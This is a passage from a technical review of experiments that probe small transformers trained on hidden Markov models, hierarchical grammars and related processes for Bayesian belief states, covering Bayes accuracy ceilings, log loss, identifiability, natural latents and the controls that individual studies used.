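The best possible accuracy depends on the machine and on which symbols the guesser has seen, not on the network. By the data-processing argument, a powerful enough probe could reach that accuracy from the activations of almost any network.

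*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. In three versions of the experiment, the symbols gave strong, moderate or weak evidence about the state. Linear probes identified the state correctly 55.1, 51.2 and 37.0 percent of the time. The best possible accuracies were 55.7, 51.7 and 38.0 percent, so the probes were always within about a point of them.

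Closeness to the ceiling means less in the third case than in the first. The transition probabilities that X used imply that the machine spends roughly 36 percent of its time in its most common state. A probe that ignored the activations and always named that state would score about 36 percent, only two points below the ceiling. A score near the ceiling is therefore informative only if the ceiling is well above what such guessing achieves.

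*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) shows that the ceiling can also be calculated for something closer to real text. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions, with a 5 percent chance at each token of switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring. Jerpelea could compute how likely each token was under each direction, which made it possible to run the exact belief update. Using this update to identify the active direction gave the best possible accuracy, 76.2 percent of tokens. A linear probe on a small transformer trained on the text was correct at 57.7 percent of tokens, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

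The remaining gap of 18.5 points has several possible causes. The transformer may have inferred the direction imperfectly, or inferred it well in a form that a linear probe can't read. It also had a harder task, because it had to estimate the writer's probabilities from the text, while the optimal observer was given the exact values.

### Three targets, and scores above the ceiling

A report that a probe "predicts the hidden state" could refer to any of three training targets: the machine's actual state, the belief before the current symbol, or the belief after it. Even a perfect observer can't always determine the actual state from the symbols, so accuracy on that target has a ceiling below 100 percent. A belief is a fixed function of the symbols, so a probe for it could in principle have no error, and the experimenter should compare its error with zero.

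The two beliefs are easy to confuse because the right one to compare with an activation depends on how the network receives its input. X's transformers receive a start marker before the first symbol. At the position where they predict $x_t$, they have received only the symbols before $x_t$, so X compares the activation there with $b_t^-$. In a network without a start marker, the activation at position $t$ usually reflects $x_t$ too, so the matching target is $b_t^+$.

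In the two-state machine, an error of one position in where activations are taken changes the accuracy ceiling a lot. For guessing the state at the second tick, the ceiling is 0.740 given only the first symbol, 0.800 given the first two, and 0.855 given the first three. The third symbol helps because what the machine prints next is also evidence about the state it was in. If an experimenter took activations from the third position by mistake, a good probe would score about 0.85 and seem to beat the ceiling of 0.80. If the activations came from the first position, even a perfect probe would score 0.74 and seem to fall short.

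No valid method can beat the ceiling on average, so a score reliably above it is a sign of a mistake. The cause may be misalignment, or leakage if the experimenter didn't hold out whole sequences. The experimenter may also have calculated the ceiling for the wrong machine, for instance by assuming a uniform distribution over starting states when the sequences used a different one. A score slightly above the ceiling may just reflect sampling error. With 10,000 independent test sequences and a ceiling of 0.800, the standard error is 0.004, so a score of 0.805 is unremarkable, but 0.820 needs an explanation.

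### Reaching the ceiling without the belief

A probe can also reach the best possible accuracy when the activations contain much less information than the full belief. After two symbols, the belief in A is 0.919 for the sequence 00, 0.584 for 10, 0.416 for 01 and 0.081 for 11. The most probable state always matches the last symbol, so a rule that uses only that symbol makes the same guesses as an observer with the full belief. Both are right with probability $0.592 + 0.208 = 0.800$.

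Someone who tracks the full belief is better at judging when they might be wrong than someone who remembers only the last symbol. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, measures this difference. Someone who remembers only the last symbol must give the matching state a probability of 0.8 every time, so their average log loss is 0.500 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Someone who tracks the full belief can be more confident in some cases than in others, which lowers the average to 0.422 nats.

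| Symbols seen | What the guesser keeps | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Last symbol | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Full belief | 0.800 | 0.422 |
| 3 | Last symbol | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 3 | Winner of a majority vote | 0.823 | 0.467 |
| 3 | Full belief | 0.823 | 0.394 |

After three symbols, accuracy begins to distinguish the last-symbol rule from the belief. Following 001, the two earlier 0s just outweigh the final 1, so the belief in A is 0.559, while the rule gives B. The two disagree only on 001 and 110, which make up 19 percent of cases, and even there the better guess is right only 56 percent of the time. The ceiling, 0.823, is therefore only slightly higher than the rule's accuracy. But the best guess is always the state favored by most of the three symbols, so a probe could reach the ceiling on a network that stored only that state, and only log loss would show that the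 network had not kept the strength of the belief.

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) calls a representation Bayes-sufficient for a given loss if some function of it makes the best possible decision under that loss. To maximise accuracy, the representation has to preserve only the most probable class. Minimising squared error requires the average value, and minimising log loss requires the whole probability distribution. If a class has probability 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for another, the two inputs can share a representation if the goal is to maximise accuracy, but not if it is to minimise log loss. By this definition, the last of two symbols is Bayes-sufficient for naming the machine's state but not for giving that state's probability.

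Sevetlidis also separates sufficient representations from minimal ones, which hold nothing beyond what the loss requires. An activation that stored both symbols would be sufficient for naming the state but not minimal, and accuracy at the ceiling doesn't show whether an activation stores both symbols or only the last one. An experimenter who wants to show that a network tracks the belief should therefore score the probe's probabilities instead of its guesses, and include enough test sequences on which simple rules and the belief lead to different predictions.

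### From perfect prediction to representation

Why should a network that learns only to predict the next symbol carry a belief at all? Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, offer an argument from optimal prediction. Split the network into two parts. The first turns the sequence so far into an activation, $h_n = f(x_{1:n})$, and the second turns the activation into a forecast, $g(h_n)$. Suppose the forecast is perfect, so that for every sequence

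$$g(h_n) = p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

The second part receives nothing but the activation, so the activation must contain everything about the past that matters for the next symbol. In other words, it is a predictive sufficient statistic for that symbol:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid h_n).$$

For a hidden Markov model, the belief is such a statistic, because the forecast is a weighted sum of its entries:

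$$p(x_{n+1} = x \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_i b_{n+1}^-(i)\,E_{ix}.$$

Zhang and colleagues add that a single network layer can easily compute such a sum, so a network could plausibly store the belief. Their probes decoded the belief from small transformers.

The argument proves that the activation determines the forecast. Whether the activation also determines the belief depends on the machine. In the two-state machine, the probability that the next symbol is 0 equals $0.2 + 0.6\,b$, where $b$ is the belief in A just before that symbol. Since $b$ can be calculated from this probability, the activation of a perfect forecaster of this machine must also determine the belief.

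To forecast the next symbol, a language model takes weighted sums of the last layer's activations and converts them to probabilities. In this machine, the forecast favours 0 exactly when the belief favours A, so if the model forecasts perfectly, its output weights already form a linear probe that reaches the best possible accuracy. We can therefore predict that a linear probe on the last layer will succeed without running it. A probe is more informative on an earlier layer, or on a machine where the forecast for the next symbol doesn't determine the belief.

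The zero-one-random process from *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* is a machine of that kind. It prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the next symbol is random and the one after it is 0. After 10, the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 0.75. A network could therefore predict the next symbol as well as possible from an activation that is identical for both pasts, even though they give different forecasts for the symbol after that.

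Shalizi and Shalizi state in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that a statistic that is sufficient for the next symbol is sufficient for the whole future if it is also recursive, meaning that one can compute its next value from only its present value and the new symbol. This is because one can then forecast a symbol, update the statistic with it, and repeat indefinitely. A recurrent network's state is recursive by construction, since it is the only memory the network passes from one step to the next.

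A transformer can use its activations from all earlier positions, so the latest one doesn't have to contain everything needed for prediction. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some processes there is a perfect next-token predictor whose final-layer activation is not a belief state in this stronger sense, and that training a model to predict several tokens at once doesn't rule this out. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* also trains transformers to make each final-layer activation predictable from the previous one and the new token. It proves that if a model succeeds at both this and next-token prediction, the activation is a belief state. For ordinary transformers, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* proposes the weaker hypothesis that the belief is present somewhere across the layers at each position. If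 so, a probe on the last layer may fail even though the activations across all layers contain the belief.

Real networks are also only nearly optimal, and a nearly optimal network can still leave out a lot of information. After two symbols of the two-state machine, predicting the third from the full belief gives a loss of 0.638 nats, while predicting it from the second symbol alone gives 0.651. A network could therefore ignore the first symbol and be only 0.013 nats worse than optimal. X stopped training once a model came within 0.02 nats of the optimum, though it used different machines, on which the same margin may allow fewer shortcuts. The argument from optimal prediction gives researchers a good reason to look for a belief in a well-trained network, but they still have to check that it is there.

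### Machines that no sequence can tell apart

Even if a network predicts perfectly and a probe recovers the belief without error, the network need not have discovered the machine. We can see why from the machine that replaces A with two copies, A1 and A2, and tosses a fair coin to choose between them.

At the start, the weights of A1 and A2 in the belief update add up to the old weight of A. A new symbol multiplies both weights by the same factor, and a transition sends the same fraction of each to B. Their sum therefore still equals the old weight of A after every step, so the split does not change the probability of any sequence.

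A predictor can therefore be optimal without distinguishing the copies, even if the machine stays in one copy for a long time. The new machine could enter either A1 or A2 each time it returns from B, then stay in that copy for as long as it would have stayed in A. Even with unlimited data, no one could tell which copy it had entered.

Splitting A into A1 and A2 lowers the Bayes ceiling without changing the network. After two symbols, the ceiling is 0.800 for naming A or B, but 0.622 for naming A1, A2 or B. A probe that reached 0.622 would be as accurate as possible on the three-state machine, but it would still be guessing between A1 and A2.

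Regression on the belief is even more misleading. If the old belief was $b$ in A and $1-b$ in B, the new one is

$$\left(\tfrac{b}{2},\; \tfrac{b}{2},\; 1-b\right).$$

Each of the three entries is a linear function of $b$, so if a linear probe can read $b$ from a network, another linear probe can read all three entries equally well. An experimenter who generated the data with the three-state machine would find that machine's belief state in the activations with no error, and might conclude that the network had learned three states. But the same network would give the same result if the two-state machine had generated the data.

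Considering only machines with no superfluous states doesn't always exclude such cases. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) studies minimal models in which two states print every symbol with the same probabilities but have different transitions. If all transition probabilities are positive, infinitely many other models of the same size generate the same sequences.

Under more restrictive assumptions, the sequences do determine the model that produced them. According to *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013), the probabilities of three consecutive observations are enough to determine the whole model up to the names of its states. This holds if the number of states is known, the transition matrix is invertible, and no state's output distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. The two-state machine meets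 these conditions, so anyone who knows that there are two states can recover the 0.9 and the 0.8 from the sequences. The split machine violates them because its copies have identical outputs. But the theorem concerns what an analyst could infer from the sequences, and a network that predicts them well need not have made that inference.

Optimal predictors do have to agree on something. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the entire future. They call the groups causal states. Shalizi and Shalizi explain that the causal state is the unique minimal sufficient statistic, which means that one can compute it from any other statistic that is sufficient for the whole future. If a network's activations are sufficient in this sense, they must therefore distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures. (The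 name promises more than the theory delivers: Shalizi and Shalizi say that it is unclear whether causal states are causal in a strong sense.)

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, apply the same idea to beliefs. They remove every difference between beliefs that never affects the future, so what remains depends only on the sequences, not on which machine produced them. In the split machine, this removes the difference between A1 and A2 and leaves the single number $b$.

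One example from Riechers and colleagues shows how far the result can be from the mechanism behind the data. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate the process they call Bloch Walk, but a quantum system with one qubit of memory can. They found that ordinary networks trained on its sequences represent the quantum model's belief states. The networks and the quantum model use the same compact set of coordinates for forecasting, but this doesn't imply that the networks contain a qubit.

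A match with the optimum can therefore show that a network distinguishes between pasts when the difference matters for prediction and, if the probe recovers the belief, that it arranges them as the smallest adequate model would. It can't show how many hidden states the real generator had or which of several equivalent generators made the data. It also can't show that the network stores the rules of any generator, such as the 0.9 and the 0.8, separately from the forecasts that follow from them.

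In a less artificial example, from astronomy, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* notes that Ptolemy's Earth-centred model accurately predicted what people saw in the sky. The model also wrongly implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close to the Earth as at other times. An observer who recorded only the directions of the planets could not have found the model wrong.

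### When two models must share a latent variable

Some latent variables don't have this problem. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when two models that make the same predictions must share a latent variable. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. The observations must be independent given each agent's latent variable, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

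She has the guarantee if and only if a second condition, redundancy, also holds, meaning that $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda^A$ and so does $X_2$ alone. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph because any one patch reveals it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium satisfies both conditions for two distant portions of the gas, because either portion reveals the temperature and nothing else connects them.

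The proof is short in both directions. If $\Lambda^A$ is redundant, both observations contain it. $\Lambda^B$ must capture whatever the observations have in common, so it determines $\Lambda^A$. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$. He could equally use $X_2$. For Alice's latent variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observation must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which $\Lambda^B$ leaves only a little uncertainty about $\Lambda^A$ if each observation does.

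To apply this to a network, let $X_1$ be the symbols so far and $X_2$ the symbols to come. If an activation is sufficient for the whole future, the past adds no further information about the future once the activation is known. The activation therefore mediates between past and future and can serve as $\Lambda^B$, so it must determine every variable that can be determined from the past alone and also from the future alone. The language of a long document is plausibly such a variable, because either half of the document is enough to identify it. A network that predicted the rest of the document perfectly would have to carry information about the language, however different its workings were from the writer's.

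The state of the two-state machine mediates between past and future, but it isn't a natural latent because neither reveals it with certainty. If the machine instead chose A or B at the start and never switched, a majority vote over 100 symbols from either the past or the future would give the wrong state less than once in a billion times. The state would then be very nearly a natural latent, and any optimal predictor that had seen 100 symbols would have to encode it. The copies A1 and A2 are at the other extreme, since neither the past nor the future contains any information about which of them the machine is in.

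An exact natural latent exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and the observations are independent once that shared value is known. Most interesting cases meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem covers fewer variables than one might like. Even where it applies, the theorem guarantees only that the activation determines the variable. The function that recovers the variable may be too complicated for a linear probe.

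## Experiments on models trained on known random processes

Several groups have trained small transformers on random processes they designed, calculated the exact belief an optimal predictor would hold after each sequence, and used probes to look for that belief in the activations. They have mostly found what they expected from the theory of optimal prediction, and the results vary less across experiments than the controls do.

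### Three processes and a linear probe

Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of random process. In the first, they drew the numbers in each sequence independently from one distribution with unknown parameters, for example a normal distribution whose mean and spread varied from sequence to sequence. An optimal predictor needs only a short summary of the numbers so far, such as their mean and variance. The second process was a hidden Markov model with four states and 64 symbols. For the third, they picked one of 784 rectangles on a grid and drew points uniformly at random inside it, so an optimal predictor has to track the probability of every rectangle.

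The experiments used transformers with three layers and 128 numbers per activation, and linear probes fitted on separate sequences. For the hidden Markov model, the probes predicted three facts about the state at step $n+1$ from the activation either just before or just after the network received symbol $n+1$. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Target | Activation after $n$ symbols | Activation after $n+1$ symbols |
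|---|---|---|
| Belief given the first $n$ symbols | 90.8 | 66.6 |
| Belief given the first $n+1$ symbols | 53.2 | 86.5 |
| State on the most likely path | 59.8 | 80.8 |

For the two beliefs, accuracy presumably means how often the probe and the exact belief favour the same state.

Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the activation after $n$ symbols would hold the belief given those symbols. They take the lower scores for other targets, including the 59.8 percent for the most likely path, as support. That score is weak evidence because the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable run of hidden states from the whole sequence, including symbol $n+1$, which the network had not yet received and no probe could supply. One symbol later, the score was 80.8 percent. The 66.6 percent for the earlier belief is more informative. After $n+1$ symbols, the network has received everything it needs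 to work out that belief, yet the probe reads it much less well. This suggests that the activation does not simply store the whole past, though the score had a standard deviation of 20.9 points across seeds.

Zhang and colleagues ran two further checks on the first kind of process. To test for memorisation, they probed the activation at the tenth number of a sequence. The probes recovered the mean and spread of all ten numbers and the exact value of the tenth, but only noisy values for the other nine, so the network had apparently kept a summary rather than a copy. The second check tested networks on data unlike their training data, for instance normal distributions with means around 5 for a network trained on means around 1, and the probes still recovered the summaries.

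They did not test an untrained network, which might have done well on some of their targets. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) observed in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* that a transformer can attend almost equally to all earlier positions before training. This amounts to averaging the input, so the mean of a sequence may be easy to read from a network with random weights. In the hidden Markov model, a single one of the 64 symbols can reveal much about the state, and a network with random weights still passes on the latest symbol. The 90.8 percent result therefore shows that the belief can be decoded, but not that the model learned to represent it during training.

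The rectangle experiment doesn't report the best accuracy that an exact calculation could reach from the same points. When all grid squares had the same size, the probe found the right rectangle 87.3 percent of the time from 20 points and 99.5 percent from 50. With unequal squares, its accuracy fell to 66 and 88.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decoding gets worse as the task gets harder. But if no point lands in a narrow strip at the edge, even the exact calculation can't determine for certain where the rectangle ends, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with the network.

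### The Mess3 fractal

The main experiment in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* uses a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. At every step, the process stays in its current state with probability 90 percent or moves to one of the other two with probability 5 percent each. It then outputs the symbol that corresponds to its new state with probability 85 percent, and each of the other two symbols with probability 7.5 percent.

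A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and at the centre all three states are equally likely. An observer starts at the centre and moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), close to the first corner, after seeing an A. If the second symbol is also an A, the belief moves to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). If it is a B, the belief moves to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), partway towards the second corner.

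Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences gives a fractal. Each symbol has its own updating rule, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle nearer to one corner. The beliefs possible after ten symbols therefore form three shrunken copies of those possible after nine, which form three shrunken copies of those possible after eight, and so on.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol and recorded its last-layer activation, a list of 64 numbers, for every possible input of up to ten symbols. They then used linear regression to find the weights $W$ and constants $c$ that minimise

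$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c) \rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation for input $i$ and $b_i$ the exact belief. When they plotted the predictions $W a_i + c$, the fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. Regression of this kind can rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points but can't bend it, so the arrangement must already have been in the activations.

They ran three controls. The error was about the same when they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. When they repeated the analysis at several points during training, the fractal emerged gradually as the model's forecasts improved. This last check comes closest to an untrained-network control and is the best evidence that training produced the fractal.

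The fractal shape alone would be much weaker evidence. Suppose a network kept a fading average of its input by moving a point halfway towards a triangle's corner for A, B or C at every symbol. The possible positions of that point also form a fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, and a linear probe could read out the point's position. To support the claim about beliefs, the probe's points have to match the positions of the correct beliefs, so the size of the error matters more than the shape.

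A probe on the last layer can also succeed easily on Mess3 because, as in the two-state machine, an accurate next-symbol forecast determines the belief. The probability that the next symbol is A equals $0.114 + 0.659\,b_A$, where $b_A$ is the belief in the first state, and the same formula holds for B and C with the beliefs in the second and third states.

A second process, Random-Random-XOR, repeatedly generates two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same forecast for the next bit. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, but succeeded when the researchers concatenated the activations of all the layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the exact beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-bit forecasts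 poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The activations therefore encoded distinctions that do not affect the forecast for the next bit but do affect later forecasts. Here too, the error fell during training as the forecasts improved.

These results support predictive sufficiency, at least for transformers this small. The researchers note that they showed only that the beliefs are present and didn't test whether the transformer updates them as Bayes' rule requires.

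### Markovian Circuit Tracing

X ran more controls on a single setup than any other study, and these controls change how to interpret its high probe scores. Probes on its two-layer transformers identified the hidden state almost as accurately as the Bayes ceiling allows. All three versions of the experiment generate data from a process with the same four states and transition probabilities, and differ only in how the states emit symbols. In the easy version, three of the four states emit their most likely symbol at least 72 percent of the time, whereas in the hard version no state emits any symbol more than 25 percent of the time. X trained five models for each version, with different random seeds, and stopped training each one when its loss came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the optimum.

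X then fitted linear probes to the exact belief and repeated this with an untrained transformer of the same design and a list of the last four symbols as controls. The numbers are KL divergences from the exact belief, so lower is better.

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

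Training made almost no difference to how well the probes recovered the beliefs. Probes on trained models explained 92.5, 84.9 and 77.7 percent of the variance, but the last four symbols predicted the beliefs better than the transformer's activations did in every version. A weighted sum of the last few symbols comes close to the exact belief because each of the machine's states has at least a 30 percent chance of changing to another at every step, so older symbols soon lose their relevance. Training adds little because an untrained transformer already passes the recent symbols on, and the probe can compute the weighted sum from them.

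Training did help in one test, in which X tested whether the activations fall into groups that follow each other in the same way as the machine's states.

1. Sort the activations into four clusters with a standard algorithm (K-means) that looks only at the activations.
2. Match each cluster to one of the machine's states, using the true states of a set of calibration sequences.
3. Run new sequences through the model, write down which cluster each activation falls into, and count how often each cluster follows each other one.
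4. Compare these frequencies with the machine's true transition probabilities.

The table gives the average KL divergence between the two.

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, the trained model's clusters recovered much of the transition structure, but an untrained model's clusters recovered nearly as much. In the medium version, the trained model did better than the untrained one for all five seeds, by 0.049 on average ($p = 0.0086$). This is the only evidence in the study that training gave the model some of the machine's structure. In the hard version, the trained model did no better than random states, and the untrained model did only slightly better than random states.

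X also clustered the lists of the last four symbols, and the recovered transitions were far worse than random, with a divergence of 0.964 in the medium version. The lists do contain the information, since they also gave the best beliefs. K-means probably grouped them by features that have little to do with the state, such as which symbol came three steps earlier. Recovering transitions tests how the activations are arranged, and a trained model can have a better arrangement than its input without having more information.

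Next, X changed the activations. In "state forcing", it replaced the activation at position 12 with a cluster's average activation and checked whether the model's forecast moved towards the symbol probabilities of the matching state. In the easy version, the divergence from those probabilities was 0.785 before the change, 0.323 with the right cluster and 0.938 with a wrong one. The medium version gave 0.385, 0.188 and 0.394. In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters gave almost the same divergence (0.0223 and 0.0228). X also swapped in real activations from other sequences, which avoids using averages that the model might never produce. In the easy version, an activation from a different cluster changed the forecast by 0.236, and one from the same cluster changed it by 0.009.

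Even the right cluster leaves a sizeable divergence, as expected, because a cluster includes moments when the evidence favours a state without settling the matter, so its average activation leads to a hedged forecast. X made the change at a site it calls resid_post_1. If X counts layers from zero, as is customary, this is the output of the second and last layer, and the model does little afterwards except apply its output weights. The interventions would then confirm that different clusters go with different forecasts, which is nearly inevitable in a model that forecasts well, but they would not show that any later computation relies on a state.

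X interprets the hard version as a case in which the state structure disappears, but the models may simply have learned very little. Under X's matrices, knowing the current state for certain improves the forecast of the next symbol by only about 0.019 nats over knowing just how often each symbol occurs, and earlier symbols give only faint hints about the state. A model that ignored its input and always forecast the overall frequencies would therefore come within 0.02 nats of the optimum. X's models in this version ended up 0.019 nats from the optimum on average.

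X discloses the study's other weaknesses. The study has one author, small models and five seeds. The clustering algorithm was given the true number of states, and X used the true labels to match clusters with states. X added the untrained-network control for transitions after setting the original protocol. X also repeated the transition test on a second machine with different transition probabilities, and recovery again got worse as the symbols became less informative. But for this machine, X compared recovery only with shuffled and random states, so the evidence that training helps in the medium version still comes from five pairs of models and one machine.

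### Hierarchical grammars

A transformer trained on a four-state machine whose past soon stops affecting what comes next has little to learn beyond its recent input. Two studies from November 2026 used processes in which the best forecast can depend on the whole sentence.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, used a simple grammar that starts with one hidden symbol and replaces it with two or three others. Each of those is then replaced in the same way, and the symbols left after three rounds form a sentence. The transformer received everything except the last symbol and had to predict it. This is difficult because a group of three symbols can look as if it came from one hidden symbol when a pair just happens to follow the right neighbour.

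The best possible forecast comes from the inside-outside algorithm. It first works upwards, calculating how likely each hidden symbol was to produce each stretch of the sentence. It then works downwards, using the rest of the sentence to correct readings that made sense only locally.

Parley could also calculate the loss of a forecaster with different amounts of knowledge of the grammar. A forecaster that uses the last two symbols but can't tell real triples from accidental ones has a loss of about 1.21 nats. Recognising the real triples lowers it to about 0.69. By Parley's formula, knowing two levels of rules lowers it to about 0.35, and knowing all three to about 0.26. The transformer's loss fell in steps during training, levelling off near the values expected for each stage. Parley measured this loss on sentences made entirely of triples. Only about one training sentence in 8,000 had that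 pattern, so memorisation can't account for the result.

Parley then took a copy of the model from each of the four stages and used linear probes to look for three hidden symbols. Each symbol became readable at the stage whose forecast requires it. In the finished 6- and 12-layer models, the most abstract of the three was readable from about the middle layer onwards, but a probe for the missing last symbol kept improving through the second half of the network. This is consistent with the first half building up the hidden structure and the second half using it to refine the forecast.

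Comparing stages is a strong training control because the same kind of probe, applied to the same architecture, fails at one stage and succeeds at the next. This is good evidence that the model learned information about the hidden symbols, but only circumstantial evidence that it uses that information. The symbols become readable when the forecasts improve, but Parley did not change any activations to see whether the forecasts would get worse.

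Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer to the optimal loss on sentences from a grammar that replaces each symbol with exactly two others, for five rounds. Each sentence therefore has 32 printed symbols and 31 hidden ones above them. They then predicted the transformer's activations from all 63 symbols, whereas a probe usually predicts symbols from activations.

In the first layer, the activation at the end of each pair encoded the hidden symbol above the pair. In the second layer, the activation at the end of each group of four encoded the hidden symbol above the group. The symbol above a pair contains everything about the pair that matters for the rest of the sentence, so the network was discarding detail it no longer needed. From the third layer on, the layers matched the levels of the grammar less closely.

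A hidden symbol near the top of the grammar governs a long stretch of text. If the model keeps encoding that symbol throughout the stretch, activations many positions apart should resemble each other. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured this resemblance as the average dot product between activations at a given distance. In the fourth layer, it dropped in steps at the distances where a hidden symbol's stretch ends. Three hidden symbols accounted for 55 to 95 percent of the resemblance, depending on the distance. The steps were absent before training and appeared one by one as the model learned each level of the grammar.

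These results are hard to attribute to a probe, because the steps appear in the raw activations, which Cagnetta and Acevedo compared without fitting anything to the hidden symbols. The steps also come closer than a probe score to showing shared structure, because they reflect how the levels of the grammar fit together. But a step at the right distance doesn't show that the network has stored the grammar's rules.

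### When a probe looks for the wrong quantity

An experimenter who knows the best method for a task can still be wrong about which intermediate quantities a network calculates. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) give an example in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. Their data come in groups of three symbols. One stands for a cause, which is either plus or minus, and the other two stand for its effects, which each match the cause with a fixed probability $p$. The symbols appear in random order, so when the cause comes last, the model has to infer it from the effects.

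The exact belief is easiest to write as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of plus to the probability of minus. One effect shifts the log-odds by $\lambda = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ in its own direction. Two effects that agree shift them by $2\lambda$, and two that disagree cancel out. Before the cause appears, the log-odds can therefore take five values, $-2\lambda$, $-\lambda$, $0$, $\lambda$ and $2\lambda$.

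Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with only 4,051 weights each. The activations after the attention step distinguished three values instead of five, because they carried the direction of the evidence but not its amount. One plus and two pluses therefore looked the same, yet the models' forecasts were close to the exact ones. The last normalisation step supplied the missing factor by dividing each activation by its own spread. Activations were smaller after two effects than after one, so this division made the belief larger. Someone who probed only the earlier activations for the exact belief would have concluded that the models did not use the amount of evidence.

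The researchers also tested whether the models use this direction. They pushed the activation along it after a single effect and read off the forecasts for both the cause and the other effect. Bayes' rule links the two by

$$\tanh(\Lambda_Y/2) = (2p-1)\tanh(\Lambda_X/2),$$

where $\Lambda_X$ and $\Lambda_Y$ are the log-odds of the cause and of the remaining effect. The forecasts moved together almost exactly as the formula requires. This is better evidence than a change in a single forecast, because a direction that merely made one output more likely would have no reason to change the other by the right amount.

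Mohammadpour and Franke also tested a case missing from training. Each model saw three sets of symbols, but for one set it never had to predict the cause from two effects. It still made reasonable predictions there, although agreeing effects moved them by less than $2\lambda$. Even these models can't have learned which variable is the cause, because a chain in which one effect influences the "cause", which then influences the other effect, can produce the same triplets with the same probabilities. They therefore say that the variable's precise causal role is impossible to recover in their setup.

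Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, had less luck finding the quantities they looked for. Suppose we know how many goals each hockey player scored in a season and want to estimate every player's underlying scoring rate. Someone with many goals was probably a little lucky, so the estimate should move towards the rates that are common among players, but we don't know which rates are common. If we did, the best estimate for a player with $x$ goals would be

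$$\hat\theta(x) = (x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability that a player scores $x$ goals. Robbins' method, from the 1950s, replaces $f(x)$ with $N(x)$, the number of players who scored $x$. A slower and more accurate method first estimates the distribution of rates and then calculates $f$ from it.

The transformers learned from artificial data with the true rates as labels, and they often beat both methods. Teh and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict $N(x)$ or the estimated $f(x)$. These probes were less accurate in deeper layers, while the player's own count $x$ remained easy to decode from every layer. The researchers concluded that the transformers work differently from both methods.

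The probes don't quite establish this. A network could calculate $N(x)$ early, use it and then drop it, which would also produce a decline with depth. And a network that followed Robbins' method would need only the ratio of two counts, not the counts themselves. Teh and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate the method, and the one they construct stores

$$\frac{N(x)}{N(x) + (x+1)N(x+1)}$$

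instead of $N(x)$. A probe for $N(x)$ might well fail on that transformer too. Before treating a failed probe as evidence against a method, one would want to run it on a network that is known to use the method.

### From small transformers to large language models

The small experiments show that training on prediction alone can lead a transformer to carry an optimal belief, in some cases in a form that random weights and recent input can't explain. They can't show that a large language model does the same with text. Nobody knows the process that produces text, so nobody can calculate the exact belief. A belief about a million possible states would also take almost a million numbers, far more than an activation contains. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* makes this point about realistic board games and natural language, and suggests that a model would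 have to compress its beliefs. Experiments with three to five hidden states can't show what such a model would discard.

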